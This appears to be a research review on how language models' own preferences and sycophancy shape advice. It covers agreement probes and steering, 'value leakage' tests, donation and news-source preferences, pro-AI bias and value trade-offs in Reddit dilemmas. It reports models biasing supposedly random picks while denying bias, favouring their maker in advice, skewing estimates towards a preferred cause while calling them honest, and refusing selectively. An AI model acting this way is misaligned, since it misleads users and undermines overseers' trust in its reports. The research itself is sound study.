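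These probes detect agreement with a stated view, not a lasting attitude to a subject. If a model picks the flat, the probe should read high when the couple say they are leaning towards the flat and low when they say they are leaning towards the house. A direction for the model's own attitude to city living should give the same reading both times. The agreement direction could also respond to opinions about weddings or student debt, so it would not show whether the model's views on flats, cars and zoning form a single worldview feature. If the couple state no preference, the probe has no stated view to compare with the model's pick.

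The direction may also reflect something besides agreement. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction linked to a model's usual persona as a helpful assistant, which can weaken during some conversations. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may partly track this second direction, for instance by detecting whether an opinion sounds like something an AI assistant would say.

Models may also represent agreement in more than one way. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared cases where a model agreed with a user's true claim with cases where it went along with a false one. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, and steering along one had little effect on the other. The experiments used arithmetic and simple facts, so the same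 split might not occur on questions without a correct answer. If it does, an agreement probe could detect different things depending on the layer the researcher chooses.

### Steering against the model's side

Pradhan and colleagues tested whether the agreement direction affects replies. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for disagreement from those for agreement, then used it to steer each model against its own side at two layers. They steered towards disagreement when the user shared the model's pick and towards agreement when the user opposed it.

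The full push was three times the usual gap between agreement and disagreement. If a typical disagreeing prompt has a reading of 0 and a typical agreeing one has a reading of 1, the full push moves the disagreeing prompt to 3. The experiment also included a push half as large.

In the hypothetical, the full push moved Qwen's average score from +1.29, on the side of its own pick, to −1.76, on the opposite side. Ministral's replies also reversed. Muse's replies barely moved, and the probe was weakest for that model. The half push had intermediate effects in all three models. When the researchers steered only the conversations where the user disagreed with the model's pick, replies to moral questions moved towards the user's position.

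About half of Ministral's replies became garbled under the full push, and the researchers excluded them. The half push is better evidence for that model because 96% of the replies remained usable and they moved in the same direction.

According to the paper's abstract, steering reverses the "advice", but the main steering tests used the hypothetical scenario, in which the decision was not the user's own. Steering may well have a similar effect on advice, where the model's own position had about the same influence. But models also followed users less closely when giving advice, so steering them towards agreement might work less well.

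In one control, a push of the same size in a random direction barely changed the replies, though Qwen's shifted slightly away from the result of the real push.

The other control is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Removing the agreement direction altogether did not change the replies, so the direction may not cause the lean in ordinary replies. Pradhan and colleagues suggest instead that the models store the same information in more than one place. That is plausible, since Tam also found that removing a political direction had uneven effects. But Venkatesh and Kurapath's objection applies here too, because the strong push may have worked through a mechanism the models do not normally use.

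The researchers could test this by copying activations between real prompts, as Sun and colleagues did. They could copy the activations from a prompt in which the couple favour the flat into one in which they favour the house, and check whether the model then replies as if the couple agreed with its pick.

### Is there an output policy?

Pradhan and colleagues explain their results with an output policy. They propose that a model always represents internally whether it agrees with the view in a prompt, but that training lets this affect its answers to requests for help and not its arguments for an assigned side.

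Several of the researchers' findings support this account. The probe works in all three framings, yet the replies lean towards the model's pick mainly in two of them. Every model can set its pick aside when asked, so a lack of ability cannot explain why Grok leans towards its own side and GPT mostly follows the user. But the researchers did not compare versions of a model from different stages of training, so they cannot say what produced the differences or whether any company intended them.

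The steering test on advocacy adds less support than it first seems to. It steered only the requests to argue against the model's own pick, pushing the model to agree with the side it had to defend. The model was already defending that side at almost full strength, so the push could do little to strengthen its arguments. A better test would have pushed the model to disagree with that side and checked whether its arguments became weaker.

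Qwen's result also does not fit the claim that the direction has no effect in advocacy. Steering raised the influence of Qwen's own position there from 0.03 to 0.50, which is higher than five of the six models scored on policy questions in the hypothetical. The researchers steered only one reply in each pair, so those replies must have moved about 0.94 points towards Qwen's own pick. A push towards agreement should have had the opposite effect, so the steering may have made the arguments worse.

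A simpler explanation for the difference between framings is that a model's own leanings have more influence when the instructions leave more undecided. An advocacy prompt specifies which side to support, whereas "Help me think this through" leaves that open. Researchers could compare the two explanations by making the request for help more specific in small steps, for example by asking for three points in favour of each home and then for a recommendation. The influence of the model's leanings should fall gradually as the instructions become stricter if this explanation is right, and more suddenly if the model follows a policy tied to the type of request.

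### Letting the probe decide when to steer

If a probe can detect disagreement before a reply begins, a system could use the probe to decide when to steer. Existing methods already steer only some prompts. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a method that checks a prompt's activations and makes the model refuse only if they meet a condition. *GAPS* (2026) lists several later methods that use probes or similar devices to turn steering on or adjust its strength.

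Pradhan and colleagues' version uses the steered reply only when the probe predicts that the model disagrees with the user. They report that this moves replies towards what the user prefers, much as steering with the correct labels does. The probe makes many mistakes, though:

| Model | Disagreements the probe caught | Agreements it mistook for disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 77% | 26% |
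| Qwen3.8-27B | 70% | 19% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 51% | 34% |

Suppose 1,000 couples consult Ministral, and half of them prefer the home it would not pick. At these rates, the system would steer 385 of those 500 conversations and miss 115. It would also steer 130 of the other 500 by mistake. The error rates in practice would probably be higher, because the researchers measured these rates on the same data they used to fit the probes.

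They also simulated the system by combining replies from earlier steered and unsteered runs, which makes the effect of its mistakes hard to judge. In the steered runs, they had pushed the model towards disagreement whenever the user shared the model's choice. A live system that mistook such a user for someone who disagreed would instead push the model towards even stronger agreement. In the simulation, the model might therefore argue against a home that it and the couple both favour, while in a live system it might praise that home too much.

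Other methods have failed when the condition for steering was unreliable. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that conditional activation steering treated ordinary maths problems as harmful requests, so the models refused to answer and scored 0% on two maths tests. A probe for disagreement could likewise react to a difficult mortgage question or an unusual writing style.

Steering towards agreement may also affect how a model responds to factual claims, as well as opinions. Buchan steered Llama 3 8B towards disagreement to make it less sycophantic, but the model also became 20% less likely to agree with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. Pradhan and colleagues' steering towards agreement could have the reverse side effect and make a model accept a couple's mistaken belief about commuting times.

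Even if this remedy worked perfectly, the advice would not be neutral, because the remedy reduces the model's influence by making the model follow the user. A couple leaning towards the house because they had underestimated the drive might no longer hear the objection they needed. Pradhan and colleagues also propose training models to disclose their views, which would let the model still raise the objection and tell the couple that it had its own preference.

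### Longer conversations and undecided users

In all of Pradhan and colleagues' hypothetical and advice prompts, the user states a preference and receives a single reply. Real conversations often start without a stated preference and continue after the first answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Another model played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. The 38 topics included abortion, vaccines and a wealth tax.

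In one version, the user kept asking for the model's opinion. In the other, the user never asked but argued with increasing force. A judge model then decided which side, if any, the final reply supported. The median model sided with the user, whichever side they took, on 50% of topics when asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. An attitude that affects a model's first answer to the couple might therefore have much less effect once they argue back.

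In the arguments, Llama 4 Maverick sided with the user on 95% of topics, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to one side on 55% of topics in both versions, whichever kind of user it was talking to. The judge may have overestimated how often models gave in, because it treated conceding the user's arguments as a sign of support. A model can accept a good argument without changing its recommendation.

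Nearly all the larger models sided with the user on whether veganism is an ethical duty, even when the user asked for the model's own opinion. This does not show what they would suggest to someone who just wants ideas for dinner.

None of Pradhan and colleagues' five domains covers where to live, what to eat or how to raise children. A model might treat the choice of a home as a matter of taste, like a question about social conventions, or as a political issue. If it is treated as political, Claude might decline to choose and GPT might follow the couple's preference. Even within public policy, own influence ranged from 0.04 in Muse to 1.52 in Grok, so a figure for one model or subject cannot be applied to another. Researchers would need to ask each model housing questions in the same four framings, and add a fifth in which the couple have no preference.

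## Preferences that shape practical answers without being disclosed

Suppose the couple have no preference between the flat and the house and ask the chatbot to pick one at random. A fair method would pick each home for about half of such couples. If the chatbot picks the flat for 70 couples out of 100, its own preference may be affecting the result, but a couple who see only one pick cannot notice this.

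Betley and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with weekend plans as one of their tests for *value leakage*, which occurs when a model's values influence its answer in a way that goes against what the user asked for or would want. They define values as preferences that follow some general principle, such as wanting good outcomes for the world. They do not assume that a model acts on the same values in every situation.

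### Random picks that follow a preference

The researchers listed 100 things for a group of friends to do on a weekend in Los Angeles, from a hike in a state park to a hunting trip. Each model scored every activity from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer), and the researchers averaged 20 scores per activity. They then tested 10,000 pairings of activities in new conversations. In each, a user described a group split between the two activities and asked the model to pick one "completely at random", ignoring any preferences.

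For GPT-5.5, an activity's score correlated at 0.82 with how often the model picked it. This measures how consistently the picks followed the scores, not how many picks the preference changed.

Giving the model a source of randomness solved only part of the problem. One tool returned the current time to the microsecond. To use it fairly, the model could decide beforehand that, for example, an even last digit means the first activity. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every reply but often chose its rule after seeing the time, and the correlation was still 0.53. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Heads usually means the first option, so the model has less room to invent a rule afterwards.

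Claude Opus 4.7 also changed its rule in some replies. It had scored climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one reply, its rule was that an even number selected Mount Baldy, and the number was even. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so the model used a different rule that selected Mount Baldy.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were strongly biased at lower reasoning settings but showed no bias when set to reason for as long as possible before answering. All the other models tested, from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, showed some bias. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may intend to be fair but need enough reasoning to correct an automatic leaning.

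The scores might reflect what a model thinks is good for the user rather than what it prefers. To check, the researchers also had the models score how good each activity would be for the user. The preference scores usually predicted the picks better, and models rarely picked some controversial activities that they disliked but had rated as good for the user. But the two sets of scores were so similar that the researchers could not rule out this explanation. A pick made for the user's good would still go against the request, as it would if a chatbot chose the flat for the couple because walking is healthy.

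### Estimating the share of biased answers

To estimate how many answers a preference changed, Betley and colleagues compare two sets of answers to matched prompts. Let *p*₀ be the share of answers on the side the model prefers in the comparison set, and *p*₁ the share when the prompt includes the detail that might trigger the preference. They assume that a fraction *q* of the second set is biased and always lands on the preferred side, and that the rest behave like the comparison set. Then

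*p*₁ = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*₀

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

For random picks, *p*₀ is 0.5. If the chatbot picks the flat for 70 couples out of 100, *q* is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 40%. Of the 100 picks, 40 are biased and all go to the flat. The other 60 are fair, so half of them also go to the flat, which brings the total to 70.

The simple difference of 20 percentage points would be the right figure only if the bias never affected answers where the model would have picked the flat anyway, which Betley and colleagues consider implausible. But their own assumption, that the bias controls some answers and leaves the others alone, is also strong. On a question with a numerical answer, a preference might shift every estimate slightly. That could also raise the share on the preferred side from 50% to 70%, but all the answers would be biased, not 40% of them. The estimate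 is therefore more reliable as a measure of the bias's size than as a count of biased answers.

### Checking what the model discloses

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, although companies often show users only a summary. Betley and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort this reasoning into four classes. The table applies them to the 70 imaginary couples for whom the chatbot picked the flat:

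| Class | Example | Picks for the flat | Counted as biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the influence | "I'm choosing the flat because I favour walkable areas." | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions a possible influence | "I may have a leaning towards walkable areas." | 10 | 10 |
| Omits it | No reference to any leaning | 5 | 5 |
| Denies it | "This choice is completely random." | 50 | 20 |

About 40 of these picks are biased, but nobody can tell which. Betley and colleagues assign the bias in the order most favorable to the model: first to admissions, then to mentions, omissions and finally denials. The first three classes can account for at most 20 of the biased picks, so at least 20 of the denials must be false. The number could be higher, because some picks in the first three classes may have been fair.

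They call value leakage *covert* if a user who believed the model's statements would think the answer was unbiased. Most of the bias in the leisure experiment was covert. The models usually wrote that the pick was random, or that they could not be perfectly random but would try.

In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between fishing from a pier, which it had scored at 53, and a trip to watch a bullfight, which it had scored at about 16. It wrote in its reasoning that secretly rigging the choice would be dishonest, and that it kept returning to the first option, "which suggests bias". It then picked fishing, and the classifier labeled its answer to the user as denying any influence.

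### Advice that involves the model's own maker

Another test resembles an ordinary request for career advice. A research engineer with a very interesting job has an offer from another company for much less interesting work, with slightly higher pay and a small team to lead. Two friends claim that research supports choosing interesting work almost regardless of anything else. The engineer asks whether this is true and wants only the names of relevant papers, with two-sentence summaries.

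The researchers varied the two employers among Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A judge model scored each summary from 0 (argues for staying) to 100 (argues for leaving). The employers' names have no bearing on what past research found, so they should not affect the average score. Yet all the Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the engineer already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

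Part of the difference came from which papers the models cited. *Crafting a Job*, a 2001 paper by Wrzesniewski and Dutton, argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, an argument that makes a dull job offer seem less of a problem. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer.

The rest came from how the models described the papers. Fable's summaries of *Crafting a Job* scored 60 on average in the first case and 53 in the second. One summary that favoured leaving included the point that a team leader has more freedom to reshape the work, while one that favoured staying included a warning that reshaping has limits. This is emphasis framing, since both summaries could be fair descriptions of the same paper.

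Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of replies. The exception was Fable, which mentioned a conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer and in 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. The bias was also larger when Anthropic had made the offer.

In the next test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. All three Claude models tested gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was another firm. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 3.2 for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 1.2 points higher when the user named Google.

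Such small gaps would rarely change an investment decision, and the researchers could detect them only because they collected 21,000 answers from each model. The models may also have read the question as partly about the company's own prospects, which would make its name relevant. A second version of the question made that reading less likely. The user quoted a post that tagged a company and was sceptical about language models, then asked how likely *any* company was to reach human-level AI with such models by 2035. Opus 4.7 still gave a probability about 3 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic.

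In the investment test, Claude often mentioned its conflict of interest but rarely said whether the conflict had affected its estimate. In one answer, Opus 4.8 first told the user to be sceptical because Anthropic had made the model, then promised to reason as neutrally as possible. Its estimate was 45%, compared with a median of 50% when the user named other companies. The warning was useful, but the user could not tell from it which way to adjust the number.

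Betley and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's values. It discusses Anthropic's mission and commercial success at length, but says Claude should not favour the company's interests when helping people. OpenAI's equivalent document puts more weight on following instructions, which might explain why its models did better here.

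But a model that shows no bias towards its maker may not prefer its maker in the first place, so a low score does not prove that it keeps its preferences out of its answers. The researchers also designed most of their tests by trying them on Claude first, which probably makes Claude look worse than its competitors.

### A bet about giraffes

The bias was largest in the least realistic test. In it, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of some obscure quantity, such as the total number of black spots on the world's giraffes. The user also mentions a bet in which the user and a friend will give money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. A matched prompt swaps the two causes. The researchers set the threshold at the median of the model's estimates without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should send the money to the good cause half the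 time.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90% of the time, for a *q* of about 0.8. GPT-5.6 landed there 58% of the time, for a *q* of 0.16, the lowest of the leading models.

In their reasoning, Qwen3.6 and Gemini often stated that they were aiming for an answer that helped the good cause. Claude models mostly denied doing this. In one example, the estimate had to be below 40 million to help the good cause. Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and revised its figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

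These tests ran the models without the long set of standing instructions that companies give their chatbots. Adding the instructions from Anthropic's Claude app cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. People using the app may therefore get less biased answers than the models gave in these tests, though the models were no more open about the bias that remained.

Critics could object that the models are just giving users the answer they want. The user would obviously rather support a good cause, and the true number of spots is so uncertain that a model can give very different estimates without lying. If so, the experiment measures the model's sensitivity to the user's wishes rather than its own values.

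Betley and colleagues tested whether a wish to please the user could explain the bias. In this version of the experiment, the model's estimate decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, so a model that wanted to please the user should favour the user. Claude models did, but less strongly than they had favoured the good cause. Gemini barely did, and GPT-5.5 did not. A wish to please may therefore explain part of Claude's bias, but it explains Gemini's poorly. The comparison is imperfect, because users may care less about who chooses the charity than about avoiding a bad cause.

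In bets between two named charities, the user gave no hint of a preference, yet Claude models favoured Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace and UNICEF over the Red Cross. They showed no bias in three other pairs. Claude also showed no bias when the alternative to a good cause was a round of beers, which is hard to explain if its moral values were driving the estimates.

A better test would set the user's wishes against the model's likely values. The user might say they hope to keep the money, which would otherwise go to a good cause. A model that tries to please the user would then shift its estimate in favor of keeping the money, while one that follows its own moral preferences would shift it in favor of the donation.

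The objection is weaker for the other tests. The friends in Los Angeles do not reveal which activity they prefer. The investor hopes the bubble will last, but says so whichever company they name, so that hope cannot explain the difference between companies.

### Whether "covert" implies intent

A bias is "covert" under this definition if a trusting reader would be misled, even if the model doesn't know about the bias or try to hide it. A model might deny a bias sincerely because it has no reliable access to what produces its answers, just as people can believe they are being fair when they are not.

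Some of the evidence suggests intent. In the leisure experiment, summaries of a model's reasoning sometimes described the model deliberately choosing the activity it preferred, while it told the user the choice was random. But those summaries may be misleading. When the researchers examined the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 on the leisure and giraffe tests, they found no admissions of intent. They think the summaries of the giraffe estimates sometimes added a link between the threshold and the estimate that was not in the original reasoning.

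Training could also have taught models to omit such admissions, if it penalised them. Anthropic reported that it accidentally let rewards depend on the written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Opus 4.7, but in almost none for Opus 4.6. Both models denied their bias, so this accident is unlikely to be the main cause.

A user is misled whether or not the model intends it, but intent affects what would help. If a model can identify its own leaning, honesty training might make it disclose it. Otherwise, the couple could ask directly whether it prefers city living and get a wrong answer that isn't a deliberate lie. They would learn more by asking which home to choose in two new conversations, swapping the homes' details in the second.

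### Where to donate

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether preferences also predict ordinary recommendations in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They first asked five leading models, which they did not name, to choose between 72 entities that people might donate to, covering all 2,556 possible pairs. They then converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players and give more credit for beating a highly rated opponent.

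In separate conversations, a user asked which of two entities to donate to. Ratings based on the advice correlated with the preference ratings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These results do not necessarily show bias. A model might both prefer and recommend a charity because it rates that charity as doing more good. A human adviser would also normally recommend a charity they thought highly of. Slama and colleagues measured how well preferences predict advice and state that their study does not establish a causal link.

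The wording of the request may also have strengthened the match. Models often refused to choose, on the grounds that donating is a personal matter, so the researchers added "I understand that this is a subjective decision" to the request. They acknowledge that the models may have taken this as permission to use their own preferences. They also made the models begin their replies by agreeing to help and kept written reasoning to a minimum.

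Researchers could separate judgement from preference by asking each model how much good every charity does per dollar, then checking whether its preferences still predict its advice among charities it rates equally. They could also have users state their priorities. If a user cares only about animals and the model still recommends the hospital it prefers, it is following its preference instead of the user's request.

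The refusals are harder to explain as good judgement. Without the forced opening, all five models refused more often if the choice involved entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most-liked quarter of entities, compared with 51% to 61% for the least-liked quarter, though that reason applies equally to any charity.

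Preferences had much less effect on tasks with correct answers. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages for a user who would donate any prize money to one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred. On longer tasks that involved web searches or computer security, the researchers found no effect, but they used only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

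This suggests that the couple should worry less about the model's mortgage arithmetic than about which neighbourhoods it recommends visiting. But that distinction is not always reliable. In the Job Offer experiment, the engineer asked a factual question about research, and the models could still choose which studies to include.

### Trust in a source's name

Chatbots increasingly search the web before they answer, so a preference can also affect which sources they use. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026; *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names attached, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. The models were mostly small, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but the larger ones had strong and similar preferences for certain outlets.

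The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names but not the articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes made the imbalance worse.

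Considering a source's name can be sensible because an outlet's record is evidence of its reliability. When recommending research papers, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision, a distinction a good librarian might also make. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable in general, but some were clearly irrational. For example, models weighed an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding year.

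If the couple ask about crime in the suburb, a chatbot might rely on a city newspaper and ignore a suburban one, or do the reverse. Asking it which newspapers it favors may not reveal this, because the models' stated preferences often differed from the ones they acted on.

Coding assistants can favour answers labelled as coming from their own model, and hiding the labels prevents this more reliably than asking for fairness. Betley and colleagues had assistants choose the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labelled as coming from different models. Claude Code favoured answers labelled as Claude's, and OpenAI's Codex favoured answers labelled as GPT's in one of two sets of questions. Telling the assistants to load only the information needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without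 the labels, removed it in both.

### Recommending AI itself

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) looked for a preference that many models might share. They asked 17 models 100 short questions that never mentioned AI, each requesting a top-five list of things to study, industries to work in, start-up ideas or investments. The four closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, included AI in 88% of their lists and usually put it first when they did. The 13 open models included it in 75%.

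This could be sound advice, given how fast the industry has grown. The questions also asked what was best "right now" without describing the person asking, so the models had little to base their answers on except what was fashionable.

Trabelsi and colleagues checked models' salary estimates against US records of wages for jobs on H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers. For each job, they calculated the percentage by which a model's estimate exceeded the true salary, then compared AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, region and industry. The closed models overestimated AI salaries by about 10 percentage points more than other salaries, and the open models by about 4 points more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap among the closed models, at 13 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the smallest, at about 5. Among the open models, Mixtral 8x7B showed no clear gap.

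The models therefore err in favour of AI. A preference for AI could cause this, but so could news stories about enormous pay packages for AI researchers.

The researchers also recorded the activations of 12 of the open models for the names of 14 academic fields and for short phrases such as "The leading academic discipline". They compared the names with the phrases using *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two vectors align and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. On average, "Artificial Intelligence" was closer to the phrases than any other field was.

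AI was also closest to neutral phrases and to negative ones such as "The most disappointing academic discipline", so the measurement does not show that the models like AI. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that AI is a hub in the models' activations, close to many phrases about academic fields, which might make it a more frequent default answer. They caution that such hubs can arise because the activation space has so many dimensions. Activations also tend to crowd into a narrow part of that space, which makes similarities hard to interpret.

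The measure may partly reflect the form of a field's name, which would be a simpler explanation for the results. The five other fields with two-word names, including Earth Science and Civil Engineering, all ranked closer to the phrases on average than the eight with one-word names, such as Physics and Economics. Earth Science came almost level with AI, though it is not an especially fashionable career. The researchers could test whether the name's form matters by adding unfashionable fields with two-word names, such as Art History. They would also need to steer the models to learn whether closeness to the phrases affects recommendations.

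## Which values everyday advice favours

When a model advises someone on Reddit to leave a small town for a city, the advice may reflect good reasons in the post. But across thousands of different dilemmas, the model might consistently favour one kind of reason.

### Growth against connection

Chen and colleagues looked for such a pattern in 5,728 dilemmas posted on Reddit, including this one. More than half came from a women's advice forum, and the rest from forums on careers, friendship and men's advice. The posts are part of a larger collection that Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues presented in *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas* (2025). They used a GPT model to extract two options from each post, with three benefits and three drawbacks for each option.

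GPT-4o then named the main value behind every option in one to four words. This produced 2,288 different values, which Chen and colleagues merged by similarity of meaning into 175 groups, then 33, then four:

- Exploration & Growth
- Achievement & Impact
- Security & Stability
- Benevolence & Connection

Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) read each post and picked an option without explaining why. About 92.5% of their picks stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

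For any two values *i* and *j*, the pairwise winning rate is

*R*ᵢⱼ = (times the model picks the option for *i*) / (dilemmas that set *i* against *j*)

The overall winning rate of *i* is the average of its three pairwise rates:

*R*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢⱼ + *R*ᵢₖ + *R*ᵢₗ) / 3

If growth beats connection in 60% of their dilemmas, security in 55% and achievement in 50%, its winning rate is 0.55. Every win for one value is a loss for another, so the four rates must average 0.5. Chen and colleagues list the differences between the rates, and from these the rates themselves follow:

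| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration & Growth | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Achievement & Impact | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Security & Stability | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Benevolence & Connection | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

All three models favoured growth over connection, though not overwhelmingly. The gap was about 0.33 on the friendship forum, which supplied only 484 posts, and between 0.07 and 0.13 on the women's forum. Growth's small lead over achievement could be due to chance.

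GPT-4o both labelled the values and took the test, but this probably does not explain the result, since the other two models leaned the same way. The labels themselves are a bigger worry. Two of the researchers judged GPT-4o's label and reasoning appropriate for 92% of a sample of 800, but another label might have seemed just as appropriate. For example, GPT-4o labelled staying in the small town "stability", but if the poster's parents also live there, "connection" might fit equally well, and choosing the city would then count against a different value.

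Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an option can serve several values at once, and this seems to be common. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a search through 200 everyday dilemmas for ones that set two opposing values against each other. GPT-5.5 found only 57 and Claude Opus 4.8 only 49, and both models identified the same pair of opposing values in only 39.

### Why a winning rate of 0.5 is not neutral

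A rate of 0.5 would be neutral only if each value supported the better option equally often. That is unlikely on a friendship forum, because people tend to post there when a friendship is going badly.

Suppose 100 posts each involve a choice between growth and connection. The facts clearly favour growth in 60, perhaps because a friend keeps borrowing money without repaying it. They favour connection in 20 and are evenly balanced in the other 20. An adviser with no leaning would pick growth in the first 60 and in half of the balanced posts, for a total of 70. A model that picked growth in 58 would be leaning towards connection, even though a 58% winning rate for growth would make it look as if it leaned the other way.

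The mix of posts also complicates comparisons between forums. All three models favoured security more, and growth less, on the women's forum than on the careers forum. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a change in the weight the models give these values. But the two forums discuss different problems, and someone who feels unsafe with a partner needs different advice from someone bored at work. Prompts that differ only in the poster's gender would show whether models advise women more cautiously.

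Models seem to undervalue connection if the baseline is an even split, but they seem slow to recommend ending a relationship if the baseline is the advice of Reddit users. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models' answers with comments on a Reddit relationship forum. In 153 of the posts, at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving, typically because of abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety. The models' advice differed most from the comments on posts where the commenters agreed most with each other. In one case, a popular comment began "Break up with him", while the model acknowledged the poster's feelings and treated the problem as an ordinary conflict of values.

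Reddit users may be wrong too. They hear only one side and do not face the consequences of their advice. A blunt comment may also attract more votes than a careful one. *Recognition Without Authorization* treats the blunt style as a norm of that forum rather than an ideal of good advice.

### Advice for users from ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) audits individualist advice, which puts a person's own choices first, and collectivist advice, which puts family or community first. It uses national surveys as the baseline and ten dilemmas, including one in which a newly married woman's husband and both families want her to give up her career.

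Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each dilemma for users from ten countries. For nine countries, the prompt came in three versions: the local language alone, the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with that sentence. American users had one version, in English with no country named. This gave 840 answers, which two other models scored from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a figure for the user's country, based on a World Values Survey question and rescaled to the same range.

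On average, the advice scored 0.76 points higher than the survey figures. The gap was 0.92 for GPT, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was widest on women's careers and arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each. The exception was a dilemma about challenging a manager, where the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey figures.

The paper names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but its own tables give larger gaps for Russia and China than for India. These averages, worked out from those tables, cover six of the ten countries:

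| Country | Advice score | Survey figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata attributes the result for Japan to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. But Japanese users received about the same advice as Mexican and Chinese users. Japan stands out because its survey figure is so high, so the stereotype explanation depends on that figure being accurate.

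The survey figures are doubtful. Some countries score exactly 1 or 5, which according to the paper is because their average answers fall at the very end of the survey's scale. That would require everyone in the country to have given the same extreme answer. More probably, the rescaling set the lowest country average to 1 and the highest to 5. A survey figure of 3 would then mean halfway between those two averages, while an advice score of 3 means balanced advice, so subtracting one from the other would make little sense.

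Jeripity Venkata also seems to use the wrong survey questions. Question 45 is used for attitudes to divorce, but in the survey's published questionnaire it is about greater respect for authority. Question 71, used for deference to authority, is about confidence in the government, and question 75, used for gender roles, is about confidence in universities. The mismatch would explain why China has the lowest possible figure on the dilemma about the manager and Mexico the highest.

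The advice scores do not depend on the survey. They averaged above 3 for every country, and only the answers to Indian users were close to balanced. Stating the country in the prompt generally made the advice more collectivist. With the country stated, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist.

Even these scores may not reflect the models' own values. In most of the dilemmas, the user describes a personal wish that other people oppose. The married woman writes that she does not want to give up her career, so a model that just sides with the user would also score as individualist. A matched prompt could describe a woman who wants to stop working while her husband and both families insist that she keep her job. A model that puts the woman's choice first would support her in both versions, while one that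 favours careers would support her only in the first.

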